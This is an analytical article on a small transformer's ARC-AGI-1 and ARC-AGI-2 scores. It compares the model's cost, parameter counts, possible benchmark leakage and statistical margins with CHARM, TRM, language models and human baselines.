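In its description, Cognizant does not say how much filtering or ranking contributed to the 76%. The best available comparison for ranking is with Franzen and colleagues, who generated 16 candidates per task and compared ways of selecting two. Choosing the candidates with the highest probability in a single view solved 62.5% of tasks, while choosing those with the highest product of probabilities across views solved 67.6%. With a smaller language model, the score rose from 52.9% to 59.5%. A gain of five to seven points would be similar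 to the one Cognizant reports for multi-token prediction, but Cognizant's model differs from theirs in size, training and the number of demonstrations it is given.

The description also doesn't show in how many of the roughly 96 tasks it missed Cognizant's model never generated the correct grid, and in how many it generated the grid but ranked it too low. Its ranking must work fairly well, because it solved 76% of tasks and so can have misranked the correct grid in at most 24%. If it misranked the correct grid in 4.4 to 8.5% of tasks, as TraceViT and the 9% search do, then it never generated the correct grid for about 60 to 80 of the 96, and no ranking method could have recovered those tasks.

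## Running time, cost and score against other systems

Cognizant tested its system with three amounts of computation. A fast version trained for about 12 minutes, took another five to answer the 400 public evaluation tasks, and solved about 44% of them. The main version took a little over four hours and solved about 76%. A group of eight separately trained models solved about 80%. Cognizant gives no running time for the group, but eight runs like the main one would take about 33 hours on one H100.

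*H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) cites a market median of about $3.39 an hour for renting an H100, in a November update. The table uses that price and counts the main run as 4.1 hours. For each step up, the last column gives the extra cost per additional task solved.

| Version | Score | H100-hours | Total cost | Cost per task | Cost per extra task solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
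| Fast | 44% | 0.28 | $0.96 | $0.0024 | $0.005 |
| Main | 76% | 4.1 | $14 | $0.035 | $0.10 |
| Eight models | 80% | 33 | $111 | $0.28 | $6 |

The main run would cost about $6 at the lowest rate in IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) and about $29 at the highest. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median of only $1.60 an hour for November 2026, but that figure covers both the H100 and older processors such as the A100.

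These costs cover only the final runs. Developers usually train many versions before settling on one, so the earlier experiments probably cost far more than $14.

### The falling return on computation

The fast version needs about six seconds of computation for each task it solves. The main version uses about 14 times as much computation and solves another 128 tasks, which works out to just under two minutes of extra computation per additional task. Going from one model to eight adds only about 16 tasks, at nearly two hours of extra computation each. Because Cognizant rounds its scores, the $6 in the table could be anywhere from $5 to $8.

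Some of this is unavoidable, since the main run solves the easier tasks and leaves only about 96. But training eight models also duplicates work, because each has to learn the tasks that any one of them could solve, and the extra models help only where they differ. mvakde found that several runs of a similar model solved 55% of tasks between them, compared with 44% for a single run. An ensemble would score less than 55%, because it has to choose two answers without knowing which run is right.

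Training one model for longer may be a better use of the computation. In *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning*, Zhao, Wheeler and colleagues trained their CHARM system for 2.7 times its standard length and raised its score from about 80% to 84%. Cognizant used eight times the computation to gain a similar number of points from a slightly lower starting score.

Language models show the same pattern. According to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at its lowest effort setting, for $0.67 per task. It scored 92.0% for $1.04 at the second-highest setting and 92.5% for $2.33 at the highest, which is more than twice the cost for another half point.

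### Why a cost per task can mislead

Cost per task is the usual measure of efficiency on ARC, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots it against each system's score. The cost figures for Cognizant's main result and for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro count different things. Taken at face value, Cognizant's result looks about 15 times cheaper per task than the other two systems, which cost 50 to 60 cents per task in August 2026, according to TechRadar.

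Cognizant's figure of 3.5 cents includes all the training. The figure for a language model covers only the price of its answers, not the much larger cost of training it. This omission favours the language models, as Cognizant points out.

The number of tasks has the opposite effect. Cognizant's model learns all 400 tasks in one run, so they share the cost of training. If *F* is the cost of training, *v* the cost of answering one task and *N* the number of tasks, then

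$$\text{cost per task}=\frac{F}{N}+v$$

For the fast version, the fixed training cost *F* is about $0.68 and the added cost per puzzle *v* is about $0.0007, so 400 puzzles cost about a quarter of a cent each. Training a new model for a single puzzle would cost about 68 cents. A language model costs the same per puzzle whether there is one or 400. If each new batch of puzzles needed its own $14 run, Cognizant's main version would be cheaper than Claude Opus 5 only for batches of more than about 25, and it would solve fewer puzzles than Opus 5. A user could probably save money by continuing to train an existing model, as McGovern did with the Tiny Recursive Model.

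mvakde's model spreads its training cost in the same way. After critics objected, mvakde stopped charting cost per task and now gives a total for training and answering, compared only with similar models. That total is 67 cents, for a score of 44%. Cognizant's fast version reaches the same score in less than a fifth of the time but costs more at the median price, because an H100 is more expensive to rent than mvakde's gaming card. It would be the cheaper of the two if an H100 cost less than about $2.36 an hour.

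A similar problem affects the comparison with BDH-CQ, the 150-million-parameter network that scored 29.5%. *BDH-CQ* gives a cost of $0.0007 per task, which covers only the 0.85 seconds the network takes to answer on an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. Cognizant's fast version scores 44% and takes about 0.75 seconds to answer each task, which also costs $0.0007. But BDH-CQ can answer unfamiliar puzzles at that cost, whereas Cognizant's model had already trained on each task's demonstration pairs.

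The price of running a model can also change while the computation stays the same. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. At the low effort setting, the model's cost on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 4 cents to 0.8 cents per task, and its score stayed at 34.2%.

Whether to count training depends on the purpose of the comparison. The price per answer is enough for someone who already has access to a language model and wants a puzzle solved. Measuring how much computation it takes to acquire the skill, which is closer to Chollet's definition of intelligence, requires including training. But nobody can say how much of a language model's training computation to attribute to ARC, because the same training also produced its other abilities.

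### Other models trained from scratch

Cognizant's model is easier to compare with other small networks that learned from ARC data alone. HRM, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) and the Universal Reasoning Model (URM) are recurrent, meaning they apply the same layers repeatedly to refine an answer. VARC is Hu and colleagues' image-based network. LoopViT is both recurrent and image-based. *Slots, Transitions, Loops* (Gao, Schölkopf and Geiger, 2026) describes Loop-OWM, which also combines these two approaches and is designed to track objects as well as cells. *FloydARC*, by ocxlabs, describes a larger network that also refines its answers over several rounds.

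In the table, M stands for million, and a dash means the figure is missing from the source of the score. The figures for HRM, TRM, URM and CHARM come from Zhao and colleagues, and those for VARC, LoopViT and Loop-OWM come from Gao and colleagues. N8Programs published the 50-million-parameter model in *ARC Tiny Transformer checkpoints*.

| Model | Main network | All learned parameters | Synthetic data | ARC-AGI-1 public score |
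|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27M | 475M | No | 40.3% |
| mvakde's model | – | – | No | 44% |
| TRM | 7M | 455M | No | 44.6% |
| N8Programs, one adapted copy | 50M | 50M | – | 47.75% |
| VARC, one model | 18M | 18M | Yes | 54.5% |
| VARC, ensemble | 73M | 73M | Yes | 60.4% |
| URM | 14M | 462M | No | 61.8% |
| LoopViT, largest version | 18M | – | – | 65.8% |
| Loop-OWM | 11M | 11M | Yes | 68.5% |
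| FloydARC | 154M | – | Yes | 70.5% |
| Cognizant, one model | 75M | 75M | – | 76% |
| Cognizant, eight models | 600M | 600M | – | 80% |
| CHARM | 14M | 44M | Yes | 84.0% |

Differences of two or three points in this table mean little. Gao and colleagues list the middle-sized version of LoopViT at 63.8%, for example, while ocxlabs lists it at 61.2%. The URM score comes from a reproduction by Zhao and colleagues, and the Loop-OWM score is an average of five runs.

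The models also use the evaluation tasks differently. Loop-OWM starts from a network trained only on the training tasks and adapts to one evaluation task at a time. Cognizant's model and CHARM learn all the evaluation tasks together, which may give them an advantage. This may explain part of the gap between Loop-OWM's 68.5% and Cognizant's 76%. Loop-OWM also has about a seventh as many parameters as Cognizant's model.

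Cognizant's single model still scores higher than everything else in the table except CHARM, without using recurrence. mvakde had argued that researchers gave recurrence too much credit for the success of HRM and TRM, and predicted that an ordinary transformer could reach 65%. Cognizant's result is well above that, but it doesn't show that recurrence is useless, since CHARM is recurrent and scores higher.

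### What a parameter count leaves out

People usually describe TRM as a 7-million-parameter model. That figure is the size of its main network, but TRM also learns a task embedding for every version of every puzzle. With about 1,000 versions of each puzzle, this makes 875,617 embeddings of 512 numbers each:

$$875{,}617\times 512 = 448{,}315{,}904$$

The embedding table therefore holds about 448 million parameters, 66 times as many as the network that uses it. TRM is six times the size of Cognizant's model when the embeddings are included, and a tenth of its size when only the network is counted.

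The smaller figure can reasonably be defended because TRM looks up only one embedding at a time, so the table adds little to the computation needed to produce an answer. mvakde suggests calling TRM a model with 7 million "active" weights, and considers the usual description misleading because the table makes the system more like a lookup table and makes it unclear where its performance comes from.

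Zhao and colleagues trained TRM on the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks and tested it on those tasks' held-out pairs. Its score fell as the embeddings in the table shrank, from 49.8% with 512 numbers per embedding to 46.0% with 64 and 38.3% with eight. The model evidently stores a good deal of what it learns about individual puzzles in the table.

More parameters don't always improve the score, either. In another set of experiments, Zhao and colleagues compared recurrent networks that did the same amount of computation but had different numbers of distinct layers. A network with two distinct layers, each applied 12 times, had 6.8 million parameters and scored 53.0%. One with 12 distinct layers, each applied twice, had 40.9 million parameters and scored 36.9%. They attribute the lower score to overfitting, since ARC has so few examples. The training runs were short, but the results suggest that a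 small network isn't necessarily at a disadvantage on ARC, and that 75 million parameters is a lot by this field's standards.

In N8Programs' results, too, adapting to the evaluation tasks raised the score far more than using a larger model. Before adapting, the 50-million-parameter model scored 9.0% with one attempt at each task in its original form. A 440-million-parameter version scored 9.25%, although it had trained on only about a quarter as many tokens. The smaller model's score rose to 47.75% when it trained on the evaluation tasks' demonstration pairs and answered 128 altered versions of each task.

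### How CHARM reaches 84%

Zhao and colleagues at Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago published CHARM in September 2026, the same month as Cognizant's result. CHARM has the highest score in the table and 44 million parameters in total, fewer than Cognizant's system. It combines a recurrent network, a compact replacement for TRM's table of embeddings, and synthetic data.

The recurrent network applies its four transformer layers 12 times in succession, for an effective depth of 48 layers. When answering, CHARM runs this process 16 times, each time revising its prediction for every cell on a 30-by-30 canvas. Like HRM, CHARM answers without any demonstration pairs in its input, so the rule has to come from its weights and the task embedding.

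The compact memory takes advantage of something that TRM's table ignores, which is that different versions of a puzzle are closely related. TRM learns a separate embedding for each rotation and recolouring, as if they were different puzzles. CHARM learns one list of 512 numbers for the puzzle and modifies it according to the orientation and colours. It then adds a small correction for the individual version:

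$$e=(1+\gamma_{g,\pi})\odot p_i+\beta_{g,\pi}+m\odot U r_j$$

Here *p*_i is the list for puzzle *i*, and ⊙ means multiplying two lists entry by entry. CHARM computes γ and β from the orientation *g* and the recolouring π. The correction *r*_j for version *j* contains only 32 numbers, which the learned matrix *U* expands to 512. The last factor, *m*, scales the correction.

CHARM stores one short list for each of the nine non-background colours and reads the lists in the order given by each recolouring, so nine lists are enough for all 362,880 recolourings. In total, the memory takes about 30 million parameters instead of 449 million.

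Without synthetic data, CHARM scored 64.9% with both parts of its memory, 58.0% with only the individual corrections and 51.5% with only the shared part. The full table scored 60.0%. The new memory also makes new puzzles easier to learn. When Zhao and colleagues froze the rest of the network and trained only 512 numbers for each unfamiliar puzzle, CHARM solved more than twice as many as a model with the full table, which needed about 1,000 times as many trained numbers per puzzle.

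Synthetic data made a bigger difference than the memory design. The table below shows each version's average scores over three or four runs. Pass@1000 is the share of tasks for which the correct grid is among the model's 1,000 highest-ranked answers.

| Synthetic data | Memory | Pass@2 | Pass@1000 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Full table | 60.0% | 80.4% | 20.4 |
| None | Compact | 64.9% | 81.4% | 16.5 |
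| RE-ARC | Full table | 78.5% | 91.4% | 12.9 |
| RE-ARC | Compact | 80.7% | 90.6% | 9.9 |

RE-ARC helped CHARM produce the correct grid for about 10% more of the tasks. It also narrowed the gap between the two measures, because CHARM more often ranked a correct grid in its top two. The compact memory hardly changed pass@1000, so most of its benefit came from better ranking.

RE-ARC covers only the training tasks, so CHARM apparently learned general skills from the extra data that carried over to the evaluation tasks. Giving the evaluation tasks' own pairs more weight lowered the score. With RE-ARC at full strength, CHARM scored 79.3% when those pairs appeared once in each round of training, 69.3% when they appeared ten times and 55.4% at 100 times. Zhao and colleagues ran most of these settings only once, but the drop is far too large to be chance.

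CHARM's weakness is how much computation it needs. Zhao and colleagues timed single steps on a machine with eight H100s and projected how long a full run would take. The table gives their projections in H100-hours, at the same price of $3.39 per H100-hour. The figure for the 84% run is extrapolated from the shorter run.

| System | Score | H100-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognizant, one model | 76% | 4.1 | $14 |
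| Cognizant, eight models | 80% | 33 | $111 |
| TRM | 44.6% | 263 | $890 |
| URM | 61.8% | 694 | $2,350 |
| CHARM, standard length | 80.7% | 701 | $2,380 |
| CHARM, extended | 84.0% | 1,870 | $6,300 |

Cognizant's eight models match the standard CHARM run with about a twentieth of the computation. The real difference may be somewhat smaller, because about a quarter of CHARM's time is spent on 60 tests during training, most of which aren't needed for the final score. Recurrent models can probably also run much more cheaply than CHARM. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists ARM, a variant of TRM, with a self-reported 40.3% on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks at a cost of $3. Even so, Cognizant's result stands out most clearly for its speed among models trained from scratch.

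The comparison with CHARM also depends on whether Cognizant used synthetic data, which is unclear. If it didn't, its model beats the comparable version of CHARM by about 11 points, with less than a hundredth of the computation. If it did, its model is about five points behind the standard CHARM run. It would also be behind a smaller version of CHARM that used synthetic data and only the shared part of the memory. That version scored 79.3% with 15 million parameters, a fifth of Cognizant's total.

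### Language models near 76%, and well above it

Readers can check Cognizant's comparison with much larger language models against ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists two scores from the second half of 2026 that are close to the transformer's 76%. Inkling, from Thinking Machines, scored 79.5% in July, and Beam 1.0, from Reflection, scored 74.0% in October.

Most recent models score much higher. The list has 37 entries from June to November 2026 with ARC-AGI-1 scores, and only three are below 76%: Beam 1.0, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at 53.5% and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL at 22.7%. Ten entries share the top score of 98.5%, including three from before Cognizant announced its result. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, a small language model, scored 87.5%. Its name indicates 27 billion parameters, which is 360 times as many as Cognizant's model has.

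The comparison works better for older models. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set, and Gao and colleagues put the cost at $200 per task. In 2025, The Decoder reported about 68% for xAI's Grok 4 at roughly $1 per task, and 65.7% for GPT-5 at $0.51. By November, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 75% for $0.49, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). The cost of a score around 75% had fallen by a factor of 400 in less than a year. Cognizant's cost of 3.5 cents, which includes training, is lower than Gemini 3 Pro's by another factor of 14.

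The change in cost is just as large for scores around 44%. The community leaderboard lists a system by Ryan Greenblatt that scored 43.0% on the semi-private set in June 2024 and cost $40,000. It used a language model to write thousands of candidate programs for each task. Cognizant's fast version costs about a dollar, although its score is for public tasks.

The language models' scores above are for hidden tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with Cognizant's. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) also reports results on the 400 public tasks that Cognizant used. Claude Opus 5 missed five of them at its maximum effort setting and four at the setting below, while Cognizant's model missed about 96. mvakde considers language models' scores on public tasks useless, because the answers are online and may be in the training data. But memorised answers can't account for much of Claude Opus 5's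 score, since it also scored 97.5% on the semi-private set.

Cognizant's cost advantage may not last either. The price-comparison site AnotherWrapper lists scores of 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 for both GPT-6 Astra, which costs $50 per million output tokens, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which costs $3.75. Cognizant's model costs 3.5 cents per task, not counting its training, and the same amount buys about 9,000 output tokens from Gemini 3.8 Flash. If Gemini can work through a typical task within that length, it already costs no more per task.

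## How much the 76% shows: public puzzles, chance and the harder ARC-AGI-2

The 76% score, which the cost comparisons rely on, may overstate how well the model solves ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Developers can fit a design to published tasks even without training on the answers, and the published tasks may be easier than the hidden ones.

### Tuning a design to 400 known tasks

Suppose a team builds 20 equally good versions of a model, and chance typically moves each score up or down by about two points. The highest-scoring version will, on average, score nearly four points above its true level. If the team picks that version and reports its score on the same tasks, it will overstate the model's ability by that much, even without cheating.

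In the documentation for *ARC-AGI-2*, ARC Prize tells developers not to look at the evaluation tasks during development, and not to modify an algorithm repeatedly while using its evaluation score as feedback, because both leak information from the evaluation set into the algorithm. The same reasoning applies to ARC-AGI-1.

Scores alone can leak information about tasks that nobody outside ARC Prize has seen. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) note in *ARC-AGI-2* that four competitions used the same 100 private ARC-AGI-1 tasks and gave out about 10,000 scores. Competitors could learn something about the tasks from how their scores changed, which the researchers call a substantial risk. Developers who work with the public set can see the tasks and answers, and can score their systems as often as they like.

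Cognizant compared at least two versions of its model on ARC-AGI-1, one that predicts a single token and one that predicts four. It does not say how many other versions it tried, or whether it set some tasks aside for development. Choosing among versions could plausibly have added a few points to the score, but it is unlikely to explain most of the 76%.

### What other systems lose on hidden tasks

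Cognizant reports no run on a hidden set. ARC Prize's community leaderboard, which includes verified results on the semi-private sets, did not list the system in late November 2026. ARC Prize says it verifies community submissions only in extraordinary cases. When it tested HRM in 2025, it required open-source code, a cost below $10,000 and a running time under 12 hours. Cognizant's model would easily meet the limits on cost and time.

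Several other systems have scores on both the public and semi-private sets of ARC-AGI-1. Most of the figures below come from ARC Prize (2024). The o3 scores are from the 2024 competition's results page, and the HRM scores are from ARC Prize's later study.

| System | Public | Semi-private | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview | 82.8% | 75.7% | −7.1 |
| MARA and MIT teams | 62.8% | 47.5% | −15.3 |
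| Berman | 58.5% | 53.6% | −4.9 |
| Greenblatt | 42% | 43% | +1 |
| HRM | 41% | 32% | −9 |
| o1-preview | 21% | 18% | −3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21% | 14% | −7 |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% | −4 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% | −3.5 |

Eight of the nine systems did worse on the hidden tasks. The five that scored above 40% on the public set lost an average of seven points. If Cognizant's model lost as much, it would score about 69%. The five systems' individual changes would put it between 61% and 77%.

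A drop in score of this size wouldn't show that the model was overfitted. Chollet and colleagues write that the public set has generally been easier than the private one, and ARC Prize never made the ARC-AGI-1 sets equally difficult. All nine systems faced the same 100 semi-private tasks, so if those tasks are harder, every system would score lower on them than on the public set.

There is little evidence of how mvakde's model, the one most like Cognizant's, performs on the private set. When mvakde published the first version, he predicted that it would do better on the private set than on the public one, and called this a risky bet. He later wrote on Hacker News, as evilmathkid, that the improved model did about as well as the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) on private tasks, but he gave no figure. Because the two models also have nearly the same public score, his report is some evidence that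 his model is no more overfitted than TRM.

### Overlap between the two benchmarks

ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training tasks. ARC Prize's documentation says they combine tasks from ARC-AGI-1 with new ones, but does not specify which ARC-AGI-1 tasks are included. *Data Understanding*, a set of notes by an ARC competitor, says that almost all of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks are included.

An experiment in *Structured Sparse Memory for Recurrent Reasoning* allows an estimate of the overlap. Zhao and colleagues took models trained on ARC-AGI-1 and looked for ARC-AGI-2 training tasks that were new to them. They used 233 such tasks, which suggests that the other 767 were not new. If those 767 all come from ARC-AGI-1, at least 367 must be from its public evaluation set, because its training set has only 400 tasks.

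This overlap can inflate the ARC-AGI-1 score of a model trained for both benchmarks. Developers normally train on all the pairs in a training task, including the test pairs. Training that way on ARC-AGI-2's training set could include the correct answers to more than 90% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set. Synthetic data can cause the same problem even if it copies no grids. Zhao and colleagues' Re-ARC2 collection has a generator for every ARC-AGI-2 training task, so it also covers the rules of those ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. They used it only for ARC-AGI-2. mvakde left ARC-AGI-2 tasks out of his training data and warned others not to mix the two benchmarks when testing on public tasks.

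There is also a smaller overlap in the other direction. Zhao and colleagues tested the same models on 114 of the 120 public evaluation tasks in ARC-AGI-2, which suggests that the other six, worth five percentage points, had appeared in ARC-AGI-1.

Cognizant says its training data excluded the test outputs used for scoring, which, if accurate, rules out this kind of leak. But Cognizant doesn't mention the overlap or say whether it kept the data for the two benchmarks apart, and a developer unaware of the overlap could include the answers by accident. The score is mildly reassuring, since a model trained on nearly all the answers would probably have scored well above 76%.

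### The margin of error

Even with no tuning or leakage, a score on 400 tasks depends partly on which 400 they are. If *p* is the share solved and *n* the number of tasks, the standard error is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.76\times 0.24}{400}}\approx 0.021$$

or about 2.1 percentage points. The usual 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 72% to 80%. This treats the 400 tasks as a random sample from a large supply of similar puzzles. It says nothing about how the model would do on a different kind of puzzle.

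That range is the wrong tool for comparing the four-token model, at 76%, with the next-token model, at 70%. Both versions faced the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would have raised both scores. Tasks that both solved or both missed don't help to show which is better. Only the others matter. Let *b* be the number of tasks that only the four-token model solved, and *c* the number that only the next-token model solved. If the two were equally good, each of these tasks would be like a coin toss, and a standard test (McNemar's) compares the difference with the expected variation:

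$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

The scores imply that *b* − *c* is about 24, but many combinations give that difference:

| Only four-token solved (*b*) | Only next-token solved (*c*) | *z* | Chance of so large a difference if equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 5 | 4.1 | Below 0.01% |
| 44 | 20 | 3.0 | About 0.3% |
| 91 | 67 | 1.9 | About 6% |

The last row is roughly what one would expect if the two versions succeeded independently of each other. Two similar networks trained on the same data probably agree much more than that, so the difference is probably more than luck with the tasks. Cognizant would have to publish the results for each task to confirm this.

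Even a very low probability in this test would show only that one trained network is better than another, since runs of the same method also differ. For the main versions of CHARM, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.5 to 2.3 points on ARC-AGI-1. If Cognizant's runs have a standard deviation of two points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, and chance alone would produce a gap of at least six points about one time in 30. If the standard deviation between runs is one point, such a gap would almost never occur. Cognizant trained eight models independently for its ensemble, so publishing their separate scores would show how much its runs vary.

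### From 76% to 17%

On ARC-AGI-2, one model scored about 17% and the group of eight scored about 22%. Cognizant does not say which set of tasks it used, but the public and semi-private sets each contain 120, so the scores amount to about 20 and 26 tasks. The 95% range for the single model is roughly 10% to 24%.

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as ARC-AGI-1, but its designers wanted tasks that require solvers to combine several ideas. In one example from Chollet and colleagues, the solver must cut out a framed area, resize the coloured objects and fit each one into a hole of the same shape. In another, the solver must stack shapes at the side of the grid indicated by a cue such as the colour of their outlines. Other tasks contain symbols whose meaning the solver must work out from the demonstrations. The grids are also generally larger and contain more objects.

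People need longer for ARC-AGI-2 tasks than for ARC-AGI-1 tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) puts the average at about 5 minutes, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1, while Chollet and colleagues report an average of 2.7 minutes for ARC-AGI-2.

Almost every system does much worse on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. In the table below, the scores for CHARM, URM and TRM come from Zhao and colleagues, and those for o3, the ARChitects and Icecuber (the program search that won the 2020 competition) come from Chollet and colleagues. The scores for mvakde's model come from his post, and those for Claude Opus 5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

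| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Set used for ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | Semi-private |
| CHARM | 84.0% | 46.7% | Public |
| Cognizant, eight models | 80% | 22% | Not stated |
| Cognizant, one model | 76% | 17% | Not stated |
| URM | 61.8% | 18.2% | Public |
| TRM | 44.6% | 7.8% | Public |
| mvakde's model | 44% | 7% | Not stated |
| ARChitects, 2024 entry | 56.0% | 2.5% | Semi-private |
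| o3, medium effort | 53.0% | 3.0% | Semi-private |
| HRM | 32% | 2% | Semi-private |
| Icecuber | 17.0% | 1.6% | Semi-private |

Chollet and colleagues don't generally treat scores below 5% as meaningful, so Cognizant's 17% on ARC-AGI-2 is a real result. But it is no better than URM's, although Cognizant's model leads URM by 14 points on ARC-AGI-1. CHARM without synthetic data also scored well below Cognizant's model on ARC-AGI-1, at 64.9%, but got 18.6% on ARC-AGI-2. The ARC-AGI-2 scores come from only 120 tasks, so Cognizant's model could be several points better than either and still have missed that lead by chance. Or Cognizant may have tuned its design to ARC-AGI-1, or spent less effort on ARC-AGI-2.

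### Why the score falls

The most obvious explanation is that the rules are harder. Cognizant's design may make them harder still, because the model has only one demonstration pair in its context. In the task with the stacked shapes, the shapes in a single pair go to one side, so the model can't infer from that pair what would send them to the other.

A shortage of related examples also matters. Zhao and colleagues measured how much synthetic data helped CHARM on ARC-AGI-2, using the same network each time:

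| Synthetic data | Score with two answers | Correct grid in the top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.6% | 31.2% |
| RE-ARC, from ARC-AGI-1 training tasks | 28.5% | 46.4% |
| Re-ARC2, from ARC-AGI-2 training tasks | 37.2% | 54.5% |

Training on more examples of the training tasks' rules doubled the score on evaluation tasks with different rules. Much of the drop from ARC-AGI-1 therefore comes from the network's training data rather than from a fixed limit on small models. The extra examples depended on a large model, though, since Zhao and colleagues used a coding agent running GPT-5.4 to write the generators, then checked the results.

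The choice of tasks could lower scores too. Between them, the teams in the 2020 competition solved 49% of the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks, mostly by brute-force program search. The designers of ARC-AGI-2 tried to avoid tasks that could be solved this way, which removed many of the easiest points for machines. They also removed tasks that were too similar. *Data Understanding* attributes the fall in scores to more complex tasks and argues that the designers did not choose tasks to defeat the 2024 systems in particular.

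### Small models and the 2026 competition

Scores on ARC-AGI-2's hidden sets rose sharply in 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning entry, Yi-Chia Chen's Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private set, compared with 24.03% for the 2025 winner. Four teams passed 85%. These systems had to run on the competition's hardware without internet access, but they weren't necessarily small or trained from scratch. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* describes running Qwen3.8-27B, a pretrained language model, within the same limits.

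A closer comparison is a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch, which scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard, where scores are for the semi-private tasks. That is about twice the score of Cognizant's single model. Faisal doesn't name the model's developers, and the similar size is not enough to link it to Cognizant. The result shows that a network of this size, trained from scratch, can solve a good number of the harder puzzles without its developers having seen them.

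The scoring rules may account for part of the gap. The competition gives partial credit when a task has several test inputs, so solving one of two earns half a point. ARC-AGI-2's public set has 172 test inputs for its 120 tasks, enough for the rule to make a difference. Cognizant does not say whether it gave partial credit.

### Comparison with people

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), the New York University study that found nearly all of the public tasks solvable, also measured how well people did on average. After a tutorial and a short quiz, each of 946 online workers got five tasks chosen at random from the 400 in the public evaluation set, with three attempts at each and no time limit.

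People solved 47.8% of the tasks at the first attempt, 60.2% within two and 64.2% within three. About a quarter of the participants left before finishing, so the true figure for two attempts could be anywhere from 52.4% to 65.4%, depending on how they would have done on their remaining tasks. Cognizant's model scored 76%, which is above that range, so it outscored the average online worker on these puzzles.

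The conditions favoured the workers in some ways and the model in others. The workers learned whether their first answer was wrong before trying again, which the model did not, and they had to solve only the first test input of each task. But the model had practised on the demonstration pairs of all the evaluation tasks, while most workers had only a tutorial to prepare them. A third of the workers solved every task they tried, and a sixth solved none.

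ARC Prize's leaderboard gives much higher human figures, 98% for ARC-AGI-1 and 100% for ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* points out that the 98% is the score of one person who attempted all 100 private tasks. The 100% means that each task was solved by at least two people. On average, participants in ARC Prize's tests solved 66% of the ARC-AGI-2 test inputs they attempted, and the same article argues that a fair figure would be about 53%.

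Either figure is at least three times the single model's 17%. Average human scores on the two benchmarks are fairly similar, but the model's score falls by 59 points. The comparison with people needs some caution, because ARC Prize tested them in person and paid them at least $115, plus $5 for each correct task. It also kept only tasks that at least two people had solved, but this made little difference to the average, since participants had solved 62% of the test inputs before ARC Prize discarded any tasks.

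### New rules or familiar puzzles

The 76% could mean that the model infers new rules from a few examples, or that it fits a narrow family of puzzles whose examples it has studied.

The test does require some inference. Each test input is new to the model, and copying a demonstration output would rarely give the right answer. CHARM, a similar system, was also able to learn puzzles it had never practised while its main network was frozen. After training on ARC-AGI-1, it solved 43.6% of the 233 unfamiliar ARC-AGI-2 training tasks this way, but only 12.2% of the 114 evaluation tasks, which are harder.

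Other evidence suggests that the puzzles cover a narrow range. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two reasoning steps and that the same types of transformation recur. A network can learn those types from the training tasks and use the demonstrations mainly to work out which one applies. That would explain a high score on ARC-AGI-1 and a low score on tasks that combine several rules.

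These two interpretations are partly compatible. ARC Prize describes HRM's training as a way of writing a program for each task into the network's weights, using only the demonstration pairs. On that account, the network infers a task's rule by practising on its examples. The important question is how far the rules can differ from those the network has already met. The evidence suggests that Cognizant's model has a real but limited ability to learn new rules, enough to solve most of ARC-AGI-1 and about a sixth of ARC-AGI-2.

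A correct grid also doesn't prove that the model found the intended rule. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) criticises the common assumption that accuracy is a good measure of underlying ability. *PotARCin* (2026) examines this in language models by adding five tests of each rule: definition, classification, generation, editing and inversion. On ARC-AGI-1 training tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort produced the correct output grid 89.1% of the time but passed all five added tests only 58.2% of the time. For Claude Opus 4.6 at low effort, the figures were 87.6% and 37.6%.

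Cognizant's model can't define a rule in words, because its vocabulary consists of colours and structural marks. But researchers could test it on a form of classification by giving it pairs of grids that follow a task's rule and pairs that break it slightly, then checking whether it assigns higher probability to the correct outputs.
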